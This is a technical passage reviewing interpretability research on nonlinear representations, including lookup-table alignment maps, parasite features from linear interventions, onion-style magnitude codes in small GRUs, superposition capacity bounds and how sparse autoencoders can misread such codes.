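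- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as sentences and digital images can;
- no two inputs leave the same activation vector at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it without a tie;
- the network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
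- the network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models whose final layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, because some tokens may then never rank first, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Only the last assumption concerns what the network has learned.

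### A lookup table for a two-number network

A small network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and has to output a. Its hidden state is (a, 0.1b), and it outputs 1 when the first number is above 0.5, so the second number has no effect on the output. Another algorithm solves the same task with an unnecessary step: it computes v = a XOR b and then outputs v XOR b, which equals a. The network doesn't compute v.

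An alignment map can make it look as if it does. Number the four inputs from 1 to 4, and let φ send each hidden state to its input's number, written twice:

| Input (a, b) | v | Hidden state h | φ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0.1) | (4, 4) |

The first new number represents v. Copying it from the source (0, 1) into the base (0, 0) gives (2, 1). No input produces this point, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. The algorithm takes v = 1 from the source and b = 0 from the base and outputs 1, so φ⁻¹ should send (2, 1) to an unused hidden state whose first number is above 0.5, such as (0.9, 0.3). There are twelve such mixed points. Six need an output of 1 and six an output of 0, and the plane has infinitely many unused states for both. Pairing off the remaining points of the plane in any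 way makes φ invertible. φ has an IIA of 100% because it is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

No linear map can do this. With the base (0, 0), a linear map would make the first number of the edited state a weighted sum of the source's a and b. The output would have to be the XOR of a and b, which thresholding a weighted sum cannot compute.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. At each layer with a variable to place, φ gives every naturally occurring activation vector its own value in every coordinate, so that any one coordinate identifies the whole input. It then sends the mixed vectors to unused states with the right output. There are always enough of these, because a state that produces an output without a tie is surrounded by a region of states that produce the same output. Such a coordinate is an extreme form of the packed codes in the section on interleaving,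 except that φ creates the code and the network doesn't contain it. Because one coordinate must distinguish every input, the construction needs unlimited precision. A 32-bit number has only about four billion values, far fewer than there are possible sentences.

The network has to solve the task because no alignment map can correct a wrong answer when the source and the base are the same input. The swap then returns the original hidden state, so the network's output doesn't change.

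### Equality in trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues returned to hierarchical equality to see whether training finds one, using a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. Each of the four items was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the trained network was right more than 99% of the time.

They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the neurons to assign to each variable. The linear map is the kind used in DAS. The nonlinear map is a reversible network, or RevNet. Each layer splits a vector into halves p and q, replaces p with p + F(q), where F is a small neural network, and then updates q in the same way. Subtracting F(q) undoes the first step however complicated F is, and the second step can be undone similarly, so the map is invertible. Adding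 layers makes it more flexible.

They tested three algorithms. One records both equalities, one records only the left equality, and one only copies the first item and computes the answer from there. With linear maps, the IIA for both equality-based algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, as earlier work with DAS had also found. From these results alone, a researcher would conclude that the network stores the equalities in its first two layers. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the equalities were stored. The third layer may hold the equalities in a nonlinear form, or the network may have already combined them by then and the RevNet may rebuild them from leftover information about the input.

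The untrained networks make the second explanation more plausible. On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% at the first layer, where chance is about 50%. These networks have learned nothing about equality, but their first-layer activations still preserve the input, because they are the 16 input numbers multiplied by a random 16 × 16 matrix, which almost always has an inverse. The map can therefore compute the equalities itself, as the MLP probe did with XOR.

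Simpler maps reached higher IIA as training went on. This suggests that training changed how the network represents the equalities, making them easier to extract.

The algorithm that copies the first item is an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem's construction should cover it. The items are continuous, which formally violates the first assumption, but a computer can represent only finitely many values. Sutter and colleagues attribute the result to the RevNet's limited capacity, because a separate test suggested that the hidden states still encode the first item. Training can therefore fail to find a perfect map that exists, at least for a RevNet of this size.

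### Names in the Pythia models

The other main experiment used language models and a task called indirect object identification. Each prompt introduces two people and then has one of them give or say something to the other, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one yes/no variable for the order of the names, which is ABAB if the first person named (A) is the giver and ABBA if the second (B) is. It answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

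Sutter and colleagues trained maps at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the RevNet aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models become saturated late in training, with activation vectors bunched along a few directions, which leaves less variation for the map to use. Whatever the cause, a score that is higher before training than after doesn't measure what the model has learned.

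The small models don't solve the task, so they fail the theorem's last assumption. But that assumption is needed only for swaps that leave the hidden state unchanged, and two different sentences almost never have the same hidden state. Nearly every swap therefore produces a new state, which the map can place wherever the output is right.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, where it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers had a near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. One with four layers did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting words mostly from how common they are rather than from the sentence. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy and came close to perfect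 only at the end.

The linear map therefore gives the most informative curve, because it distinguishes a model that can do the task from one that can't. But the map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. IIA measures how well the output matches the algorithm's answer, so a map that scores higher than the unedited model is correcting the model's mistakes. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that even a linear map may "learn the task".

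### The non-linear representation dilemma

Linear maps miss any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Using only these maps, researchers would have concluded that the GRUs with 64-entry hidden states don't store the sequence token by token. But if any map is allowed, researchers can find a variable like v in a network that never computes it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in IIA justifies, and they point out that the older debate about how powerful a probe should be also ended without agreement. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to think the feature is linear and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

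The experiments suggest a more specific procedure. At each level of complexity, a researcher can train the same kind of map on the trained network and on a copy with random weights, and count only the difference between the two results. For the largest Pythia model, the difference is large with a linear map and close to zero with an eight-layer RevNet. This would rule out the RevNet but not nonlinear maps in general. Sutter and colleagues say that a comparison like this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, but that they can't justify this formally.

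A nonlinear map is also less suspect if its form is narrow and chosen in advance. The onion intervention is an example. Its formula has few parameters, and it worked much worse on control networks of the same size.

### Is it only overfitting?

One reply to the theorem is that its map is an extreme case of overfitting. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't guarantee that training can find the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, IIA was low.

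For a model with random weights, the map fails because the model has no learned connection between reading a name and producing it. After a swap, the map has to produce an activation vector that makes the model output the right name, so it must learn this link separately for each name and cannot do so for names it wasn't trained on. In a model that has learned the task, the later layers already copy names from the sentence, so a map that changed only the order variable should work for new names. Testing on new names is therefore more informative than using a larger test set that reuses the training names.

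Ordinary generalisation to new inputs is not enough, though. In the equality task, maps for untrained networks still scored over 80% on new random numbers. A function that computes equality works on new numbers whether the network or the map computes it. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that the network's own computation handles but the map's probably doesn't.

### The older argument about trivial computation

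Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the two change in step. Critics objected that this is too easy to satisfy. A rock warming in the sun passes through different states, and anyone can label them with the successive states of a chess program. The labels supply all of the computation, much as the lookup table does in the two-number network.

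As Geiger and colleagues recount, these triviality arguments persuaded many philosophers that the criteria needed to be stricter. David Chalmers proposed that the system must also break down into parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this idea precise. The rock then doesn't count as running the chess program, because changing one of its labelled states doesn't lead to what the program would have done next.

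The networks in the 2025 theorem pass this stricter test because the match holds for every swap. They pass only because φ defines what counts as changing a variable. In the two-number network, setting v to 1 by copying it from the input (0, 1) moves the hidden state to (0.9, 0.3) if the base is (0, 0), and to some unrelated point if the base is (1, 1). Requiring the right response to interventions is therefore not enough unless the maps that define the interventions are also restricted.

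Logical consistency doesn't supply that limit. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible relabelling a translation, and show that every translation preserves all the causal facts about a system as long as the interventions are translated too. They expected looser limits on the mapping to allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question. On that view, the Othello relabelling and the lookup table differ in what they let a researcher predict, although both are translations. The labels "mine" and "yours" apply to new boards, but the lookup table has no entry for a fifth input.

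### Conditions from identifiability

Work on identifiability asks when a method is guaranteed to recover the true variables behind some data, and how much ambiguity remains. The ambiguity is considerable when matching algorithms to networks. Sutter and colleagues cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of the same network.

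In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations whose numbers fall into blocks, with one concept for each block. They prove that an invertible change of coordinates is guaranteed to keep every such assignment of concepts valid only if it transforms each block separately, apart from reordering the numbers.

Their example of a harmful change replaces two bits (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂). In the old coordinates, an experimenter can set x₁ to 0 whatever x₂ is. In the new ones, setting x₁ to 0 means copying the second bit into the first, because 0 XOR x₂ is x₂. The value to write now depends on the current state, as it did with the lookup table. Recovering x₁ also takes both new bits, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks.

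This result explains what goes wrong when a map mixes variables, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. If each neuron counts as a block, the condition also excludes the rotations that DAS uses, because they mix neurons. The condition helps only once the right blocks are known, and finding them is the purpose of an alignment search. The guarantee also covers all possible assignments together, so a change that mixes blocks must break at least one assignment but may leave a particular one intact.

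In a small synthetic experiment, Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between independently trained autoencoders, and the edits had approximately their intended effects. A similar test could help check alignment maps. If a variable is real, a second network trained on the same task might store it too, and a simple function might transfer edits between the two networks. A lookup table built around one network's activation vectors would probably not transfer.

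### Parasite features

Linear maps can't act as lookup tables, but they can still find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this in *Parasite Features* (2026), starting from the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a model that knows English chooses between singular and plural verbs based on the subject's gender.

Suppose the model's activation vector is (g, n). The first number is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the later layers ignore it when they choose the verb. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model prefers a plural verb when it is above 0. All the test sentences have singular subjects. Take the linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) and assign its first number to gender:

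- A masculine base has the state (−1, −1), which φ sends to (−1, 0).
- Copying the first number from a feminine source gives (1, 0).
- Applying φ⁻¹, which adds the first number back to the second, gives (1, 1).

The model now prefers a plural verb. An experimenter would conclude that changing the subject's gender changes the verb, even though φ, not the model, links the two. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

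They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. Closeness matters because the map may have to amplify the difference between the groups to push the state over the boundary, and it amplifies differences within a group by the same factor.

Rotations are less flexible because they must read and write along the same direction. A swap along the direction halfway between g and n moves the masculine base only to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. If gender were stored as −3 and 3, the same swap would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would become plural. So a rotation can also produce a parasite feature, but only when the groups are far apart.

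In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. These rotate the activation vector, apply an invertible linear map to two of the resulting numbers, and swap one of them. They measured the effect on verbs as the natural logarithm of the change in odds, so a score of 2.5 means that the odds of the target verb form rose about 12 times. The best scores on the absurd gender rule in two other models were:

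| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

The more flexible map also beat the rotation on Pythia-1B, the model in the main experiment. A map of the same kind scored 4.3 on that model for real agreement between a plural subject and its verb. The parasite effects are smaller but still large, and in GPT-2 Medium an ordinary rotation was enough. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation found a parasite in that model.

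In the agreement experiment, a swap between two sentences with feminine subjects should produce a plural verb if the model followed the gender rule, but Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the output unchanged in such cases. They had little choice, because no map can change the output when the source and the base are the same sentence. The experiment shows that a gender swap can control the verb, but it doesn't show a full match with the rule as they state it.

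### The carry in two-digit addition

Two-digit addition is a more worrying case because the hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model could record that 7 + 4 is more than 9 and carry 1 to the tens digit. If it does, replacing that carry with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 99% of such sums right, and earlier work had failed to locate a carry variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, with its best results at layer 20.

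The success with 10 is no evidence that the model uses a carry, though a researcher could reasonably report it as the discovery of one. Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the same swap change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the answer by 3 because of a carry, so the maps must have joined the carry direction to other directions that raise or lower the answer. The method would therefore probably have succeeded with 10 even if the model did not use a carry.

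They also plotted the model's response across values of the two learned numbers. For actual number agreement, ordinary sentences already lay in the region that matched their own output, so those with plural subjects lay where the model prefers plural verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, ordinary inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. The example with (g, n) has the same pattern, because sentences with feminine subjects sit at (1, −1), where the model still prefers a singular verb.

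A third piece of evidence is weaker. Removing the two learned directions from Llama lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions had about as little effect, leaving accuracy at 99.1% on average. But removing directions can miss copies of the same information stored elsewhere, as it did for parity in *Refit the Probe*, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that models can compensate for removed parts.

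Sutter and colleagues' sentiment experiment tests the suggestion that generalisation would expose a false variable. The prompts had the form "The X was Y and Z", where X was a type of food or entertainment and Y and Z were both positive or both negative adjectives. They trained a map on Llama so that swapping the type of noun would change the sentiment the model reported. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives never appeared in training, the swap still made the target sentiment 37 times as likely relative to the other one. Testing on new words had exposed the maps for the name task, but it didn't expose this one, because the model itself groups new food words with old ones and responds to the steering direction whatever the words are.

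Parasite features resemble a problem that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction the model ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false. This defense is weaker for parasite features, because the model may use both directions for separate purposes. The edit can also produce a state that the model reaches on other inputs, so checking for abnormal activation vectors may not reveal the problem.

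The most useful control for a linear map is therefore to repeat the search with an effect that the model could not plausibly have learned, such as a carry worth 3. If that search also succeeds, the original result is weak evidence for the hypothesised variable, but the variable isn't necessarily missing. Llama may still store a carry in a nonlinear form, as Sutter and colleagues point out, or it may work out the tens digit without a separate carry.

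## When networks use nonlinear codes, and whether large transformers have reason to

Since a search can miss a nonlinear code or seem to find one that isn't there, it helps to know where such codes are likely. The clearest trained examples are the small GRUs that store a sequence by scale. Comparing them with similar networks that use directions suggests what pushed them towards scale:

| Network | Size of state | Receives its own output | Code |
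|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, repeat task | 48 or 64 | Yes | Scale |
| GRU, repeat task | 64 | No | Linear, perhaps with overlapping positions |
| GRU, repeat task | 512 or 1,024 | Yes | One subspace per position |
| Small recurrent networks, delayed recall | 2 | No | Overlapping directions |

The scale code appeared only when the state was small and the network received its own output. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack and Bodén and Blair's counters also store a whole history in a few numbers and need only the outermost item at any time. A pop removes that item from the stack and a letter b removes it from the counters, as the fed-back output does in the GRU.

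### The capacity argument

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code by the network having too few dimensions for a linear one. A linear code for the repeat task needs 270 directions (they say 300) in at most 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30.

But the 270 directions in a linear code don't have to be at right angles. If each position gets seven dimensions of its own, the code needs 63 in all. Seven dimensions have room for 56 unit vectors with projections of at most 1/3 onto one another, which is more than enough for 30 symbols. A linear readout for the third position then gives the correct symbol a score of 1 and every other symbol at most 1/3. Even 48 entries are enough, because five dimensions per position have room for 40 unit vectors with projections of at most 1/2. A linear probe could mostly read the 64-entry GRUs trained without feedback, which shows that networks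 can learn something similar.

This linear code is also more robust. Its lead is 2/3 at every position, compared with 0.00066 for the ninth token in the toy onion model. So a lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

Small networks may learn the onion code because it makes recall simple. A GRU's output layer applies the same weighted sums at every step. If each position has its own subspace, the network has to make a different subspace readable by those sums each time, which uses recurrent weights and gates. With the onion code, it only has to subtract the token it has just received. Csordás and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their control, in which small networks without feedback used a linear code. Larger networks presumably have enough entries to switch between subspaces.

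### How many features a linear code can hold

Language models have far more to store than nine tokens. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how much room this takes when features add up linearly. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. Leaving out constant factors,

- a linear readout of every feature needs at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and k²·log m are enough
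- a nonlinear decoder can manage with k·log(m/k).

For a fixed k, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of m, so capacity grows exponentially with dimension. The proof uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, k active features can disturb any reading by at most ε. For the lower bound, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond to many other features, and at least k of these push its reading the same way by more than ε in total. The lower bound also applies to yes/no features read with a threshold, so adding an offset and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help.

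The exponential result has little bearing on the GRUs. Reading yes/no features requires an error below 1/2, and the constants in the proof then give d = 16k²·ln m dimensions for m features with k active. For 270 features with nine active, that is about 7,300 dimensions, while giving every feature its own axis takes only 270. With nine active, the guarantee needs fewer dimensions than separate axes only above about 12,000 features.

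In a large model, the number of active features matters more than the total number of features. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the same formula guarantees a correct reading for only four active features, because it covers the worst case, in which the errors from all the overlaps add up. With random directions and 40 active features, the typical error is √(40/4,096), or about 0.1, so a threshold at 0.5 would rarely misread any given feature. Still, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed to guarantee a correct linear readout, while it only about doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs.

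This gap does not by itself favour magnitude codes, because the nonlinear decoder in the theory reads an ordinary superposition code. It searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation vector. A network short of dimensions could therefore keep its linear code and improve its decoder.

The smallest example is a pair of rarely active features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU recovers each feature almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues note that the best linear readout explains only half of a feature's variance, because the other feature contributes half of the state's variance.

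The onion code is linearly represented under Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's definitions, because the state is a sum with one fixed vector for each feature, such as 0.16·E(c) for "c is third". They nonetheless list it among the alternatives to the linear hypothesis that still need formalising. The code is not linearly accessible, because a linear probe that outputs 1 for 0.16·E(c) must output 6.25 when c comes first, where it should output 0.

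Large networks may also be limited more by how many features they can compute than by how many they can store. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute new yes/no features from pairs of stored ones. If each weight has limited precision, an architecture of width d and fixed depth that can handle every task in certain families can compute at most about d²/log d outputs. A network specialised for one task may do better. But if the bound is any guide, a layer runs out of capacity to compute features long before it runs out of room to store them, and unpacking tightly packed values would add to the computation.

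### Delayed recall

Recurrent networks don't always use magnitude coding when they have more items to store than dimensions. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks to output, at every step, the number they had received k steps earlier. Most of these networks had two-dimensional states, so with a delay of three steps they had to track more items than that.

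In a network with a linear recurrence, an input that arrived s steps ago contributes its value times a fixed vector w_s, so it moves from one direction to the next as it ages. When the output passes through a ReLU, any item with a negative projection onto the readout direction produces no output. Sharma and colleagues call the half of the space where this happens interference-free. Fully nonlinear networks kept all the waiting items there and moved each one out only when it was due. Once an item had expired, they pushed it into negative entries, which the next ReLU set to zero. Networks with a linear recurrence can only rotate and shrink their items, so they approximated this arrangement and let expired items fade.

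The arrangement works well only if inputs are rare. Suppose the item that is due projects to 1 and a newer item projects to −0.6. Each alone gives the right output, but together they give ReLU(0.4), which is 0.4 instead of 1. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues found a sharp change between frequent and rare inputs. Linear recurrences with a ReLU output spread the items still in use over about 90 degrees when inputs are frequent, but over about 270 degrees, through the whole interference-free half, when inputs are rare.

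When the inputs had five channels of unequal importance, the networks represented all five if there was no delay. With a delay of one step, they kept only the three most important, storing values from two time steps for each. As the delay grew, they eventually kept only one. They dropped channels because storing a channel helped only if the network could hold it for the full delay.

Storing items by scale would not have suited these networks. The onion code works only because every symbol has a known size, but their inputs were numbers of varying size, so a coefficient of 0.4 could mean a first item of value 0.4 or a second item of value 1. The networks also didn't receive their own outputs, so they had no signal for what to remove. The comparison is limited because Sharma and colleagues assume from the start that features are directions. This follows from the equations for the linear recurrences,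 but it holds for the nonlinear ones only when inputs are very rare.

Similarly, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that trained networks usually store a remembered angle on a ring, in directions that the output ignores.

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports that networks that recall several inputs in order need more dimensions for each extra memory.

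### What training favours

Training may produce a linear code even where a scale code would fit. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solve exactly how concept directions align as a small linear network learns. Their inputs have two binary concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the direction from circle to square separately for red and blue inputs, and define α as the cosine similarity of the two directions. When α = 1, the shape direction is the same for both colours.

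What lowers α is any part of the data that depends on the XOR of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of that part divided by the strength of shape itself, with ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)).

If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1 no matter how tangled the inputs are. With ν_x = 0.64 and ν_y = 0.25, α ends at 0.43. By Yang and colleagues' formula, if a shape probe trained on red inputs would make 2.3% errors on blue ones at α = 1, it would make about 20% at α = 0.43.

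They also find that depth improves alignment, while nonlinearities such as ReLU weaken it. They report signs of this weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. In a deep image network, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

The theory gives conditions under which directions line up, but it doesn't show that training avoids magnitude codes. Take an onion code with two symbols, a and b, and treat the first and second tokens as the two concepts. Changing the second token from b to a always adds 0.4·(E(a) − E(b)), whatever the first token is, so α is exactly 1 and the onion code is perfectly linear by this score. It is unreadable because changing the first token moves the state along the same line, whereas the theory assumes that the two concepts have directions at right angles. The theory also assumes a linear output layer, which could not peel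 an onion code. So the results support the view that ordinary labels produce ordinary directions, but they leave open what happens in a network that can undo a code step by step.

### What attention changes

A GRU has to fit everything it will need into one vector, while a transformer keeps an activation vector for every token at every layer, and attention lets later positions read from any of them. For nine tokens at a width of 64, the transformer has 576 numbers per layer compared with the GRU's 64, and this number grows with the length of the text. A transformer can repeat a list by attending to each token in turn, and it can start in the middle just as easily.

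Writing an onion code would not be hard for a transformer. Attention weights come from a softmax, so if a head's score falls by 0.92 from each token to the next, each weight is 0.4 times the one before. One head could therefore add nine tokens at onion scales in a single step. The model also receives its own output when it generates text, so a later position could copy the packed vector and subtract the tokens already written. But the model has no reason to do this when the tokens themselves are still available.

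Noise is another obstacle. In the example with 40 active features, the typical disturbance was 0.1. This is larger than the scale of the fourth token in the toy onion code, 0.064, so that token and every later one would be lost. Layer normalisation would also disrupt the fixed subtractions that decoding relies on.

The number of components that read a representation also matters. In a GRU, only the gates, the candidate state and the output layer read the hidden state. In a transformer, every later attention head and MLP layer can read the residual stream, and each starts by taking weighted sums of it. If many of them use a packed value, either each has to unpack it separately or one layer has to unpack it for all of them, writing a linear copy that a probe at a later layer could find. A linear probe would miss a packed value at every layer only if few parts of the network used it.

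### Where a transformer might still pack information

A large transformer might have reason to use a nonlinear code at a summary position, a token such as a full stop where the model gathers information about the preceding text. The closest evidence comes from artificial grammars, in which a label such as "noun phrase" stands for a group of words. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which linear probes recovered such labels from a transformer's final layer. The paper's own construction gives each label separate neurons, and it leaves open whether ordinary training puts the labels in superposition. These labels don't store the individual words, which the model can still reach through attention. The final layer is also where a linear code is most likely, because the output layer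 reads it directly.

Continuous reasoning tokens are a stronger candidate. Some models reason through a short series of activation vectors instead of written steps, and those vectors have to carry whatever the model has worked out. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a three-layer transformer that produces six such vectors before it answers. The model is also trained to write out its steps, and its internal state in that mode is the target for the state that the six vectors lead to. The task starts from a number x₁, then repeatedly multiplies the result by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

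With three inputs, there is one intermediate result. The logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six vectors, and linear probes gave it a probability close to 1. The last input, x₃, could not be read from the six vectors, but a probe at the answer position gave it a probability of about 0.85. When Liang and Pan corrupted x₃ and then restored the original activations at the six vectors, accuracy did not recover. Restoring the activations at the answer position after the second layer recovered accuracy fully. So the model carried the result it had computed in the reasoning vectors and read the remaining input through attention, as the argument from attention predicts.

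Both intermediate results were readable with four inputs, but only the last one or two were with five or more. A nonlinear code could hide the others, and none of the four methods Liang and Pan used (the logit lens, linear probes, attention maps and activation patching) would reliably reveal it. Their simpler explanation is that the task lets the model discard information. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50, so the difference between 3 and 8 no longer matters. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, only multiplying by zero erased anything. The intermediate results then became harder to read, but accuracy fell too. When the model fails the task, there is no reason to suspect it holds a hidden copy of the right values. An MLP probe and shuffled labels are worth trying on the cases with five or more inputs where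 the model still answers correctly.

State-space models come closest to the conditions of the GRU experiments, because their state has a fixed size and they receive their own output when they generate text. With fixed recurrent weights, the newest token would have the largest magnitude in the state, as in a GRU whose gates never close. Models such as Mamba have input-dependent gates, so they could in principle store later tokens at smaller magnitudes.

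The available results show little sign of nonlinear codes. *Refit the Probe* found that linear probes could read parity and bracket depth in a pretrained Mamba, but those are single values, not sequences. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) analysed small recurrent and state-space models on a short copying task with two symbols. Position in the output accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the states of both kinds of model. That task requires too little storage to create any pressure towards a nonlinear code. A fairer test would be the repeat task with 30 symbols, on state-space models of several sizes, with and without feedback.

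### The conjecture about large models

Csordás and colleagues suggest that large models may also use nonlinear codes. A language model handles an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream, so it could be under as much pressure to compress them as a small GRU. They did not test this possibility.

The theory weakens their argument as stated, because linear superposition handles an enormous number of features well. The conjecture is more plausible for features that are active at the same time, because the number of dimensions needed for linear access grows with the square of the number of such features. Even then, a model could gain most of the benefit by decoding its linear code with a nonlinear layer, without encoding anything by magnitude.

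The argument from attention has a gap because it assumes that the items already exist as tokens the model can look up. If a model has settled on several words before writing any of them, its activation vectors have to hold the plan. The order of use is then fixed, the words come from a known vocabulary, and the model receives each word as it writes it, so it could subtract the words one at a time. These are nearly the conditions of the repeat task. Unlike a GRU, a transformer can spread a plan over many positions and layers, so the pressure to pack would be lower. Still, prompts that make a large transformer plan a short list would be a reasonable place to start looking for an onion code.

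## What probes and sparse dictionaries report when the code is nonlinear

A researcher looking for a packed list in a large transformer would probably start with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it needs no labels. On an onion code, an SAE can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly and still mislead the researcher about what the network stores. Csordás and colleagues did not train SAEs on their GRUs, but their toy model is simple enough to work through by hand.

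### An SAE on an onion vector

With a scale factor of 0.4, the state for (a, b, c, c) is E(a) + 0.4E(b) + 0.224E(c). Suppose the 30 token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the SAE has learned exactly these 30 directions. Its latents (learned features) then have strengths of 1 for a, 0.4 for b, 0.224 for c and zero for the other 27 tokens. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, reconstructs the state exactly.

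The latent for c is active on exactly the sequences that contain c, so "c is present" is a reasonable label for it. The three labels together describe a sequence made up of a, b and c. That description fits 36 sequences of four tokens and 26,484 sequences of up to nine tokens.

Ranking the strengths narrows this down, because the symbol that appeared first always has the largest strength. Here a came before b, and b before c. Six sequences of four tokens still fit:

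| Sequence | Strength of a | of b | of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, b, c) | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| (a, b, a, c) | 1.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| (a, b, b, c) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.064 |
| (a, b, c, a) | 1.064 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (a, b, c, b) | 1 | 0.464 | 0.16 |
| (a, b, c, c) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.224 |

The exact strengths distinguish all six, so the SAE has not lost any information. But to use them, a reader would have to know that each position counts 0.4 times as much as the one before. Someone who interpreted a strength as an intensity, as people usually do, would conclude that c is only faintly present in (a, b, c, c).

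The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem, because the reconstruction is exact and putting it back into the network changes nothing. The misleading description also scores better on sparsity, since it uses three active latents, while listing the four tokens by position would take four.

A trained SAE would do worse because its penalty discourages small strengths. Dropping a latent of strength s adds s² to the squared error but removes λ from the penalty, so it lowers the loss when s² < λ. For nine different tokens, the first four account for 99.9% of the state's squared length, so an SAE could lose the last five and still have an excellent reconstruction score.

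Errors in the strengths also matter more than they would in a linear code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives that SAEs shrink the strengths of overlapping features, sometimes to zero. Suppose an SAE shrinks every strength by 10%. For the sequence (a, b, a, c), the strengths of a, b and c become 1.044, 0.36 and 0.0576. After the toy model outputs a and b and subtracts 1 and 0.4, a has 0.044 left and c has 0.0576. The model therefore outputs c next and recalls (a, b, c, a) instead of (a, b, a, c).

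### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers often name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In the toy model, c has a strength of at least 1 when it comes first and less than 0.67 otherwise. The strongest examples of the c latent therefore all start with c, and the obvious label is "starts with c". For random six-token sequences, this label covers only 18% of the cases in which the latent is active. A latent that covers two concepts at different strengths has the same problem.

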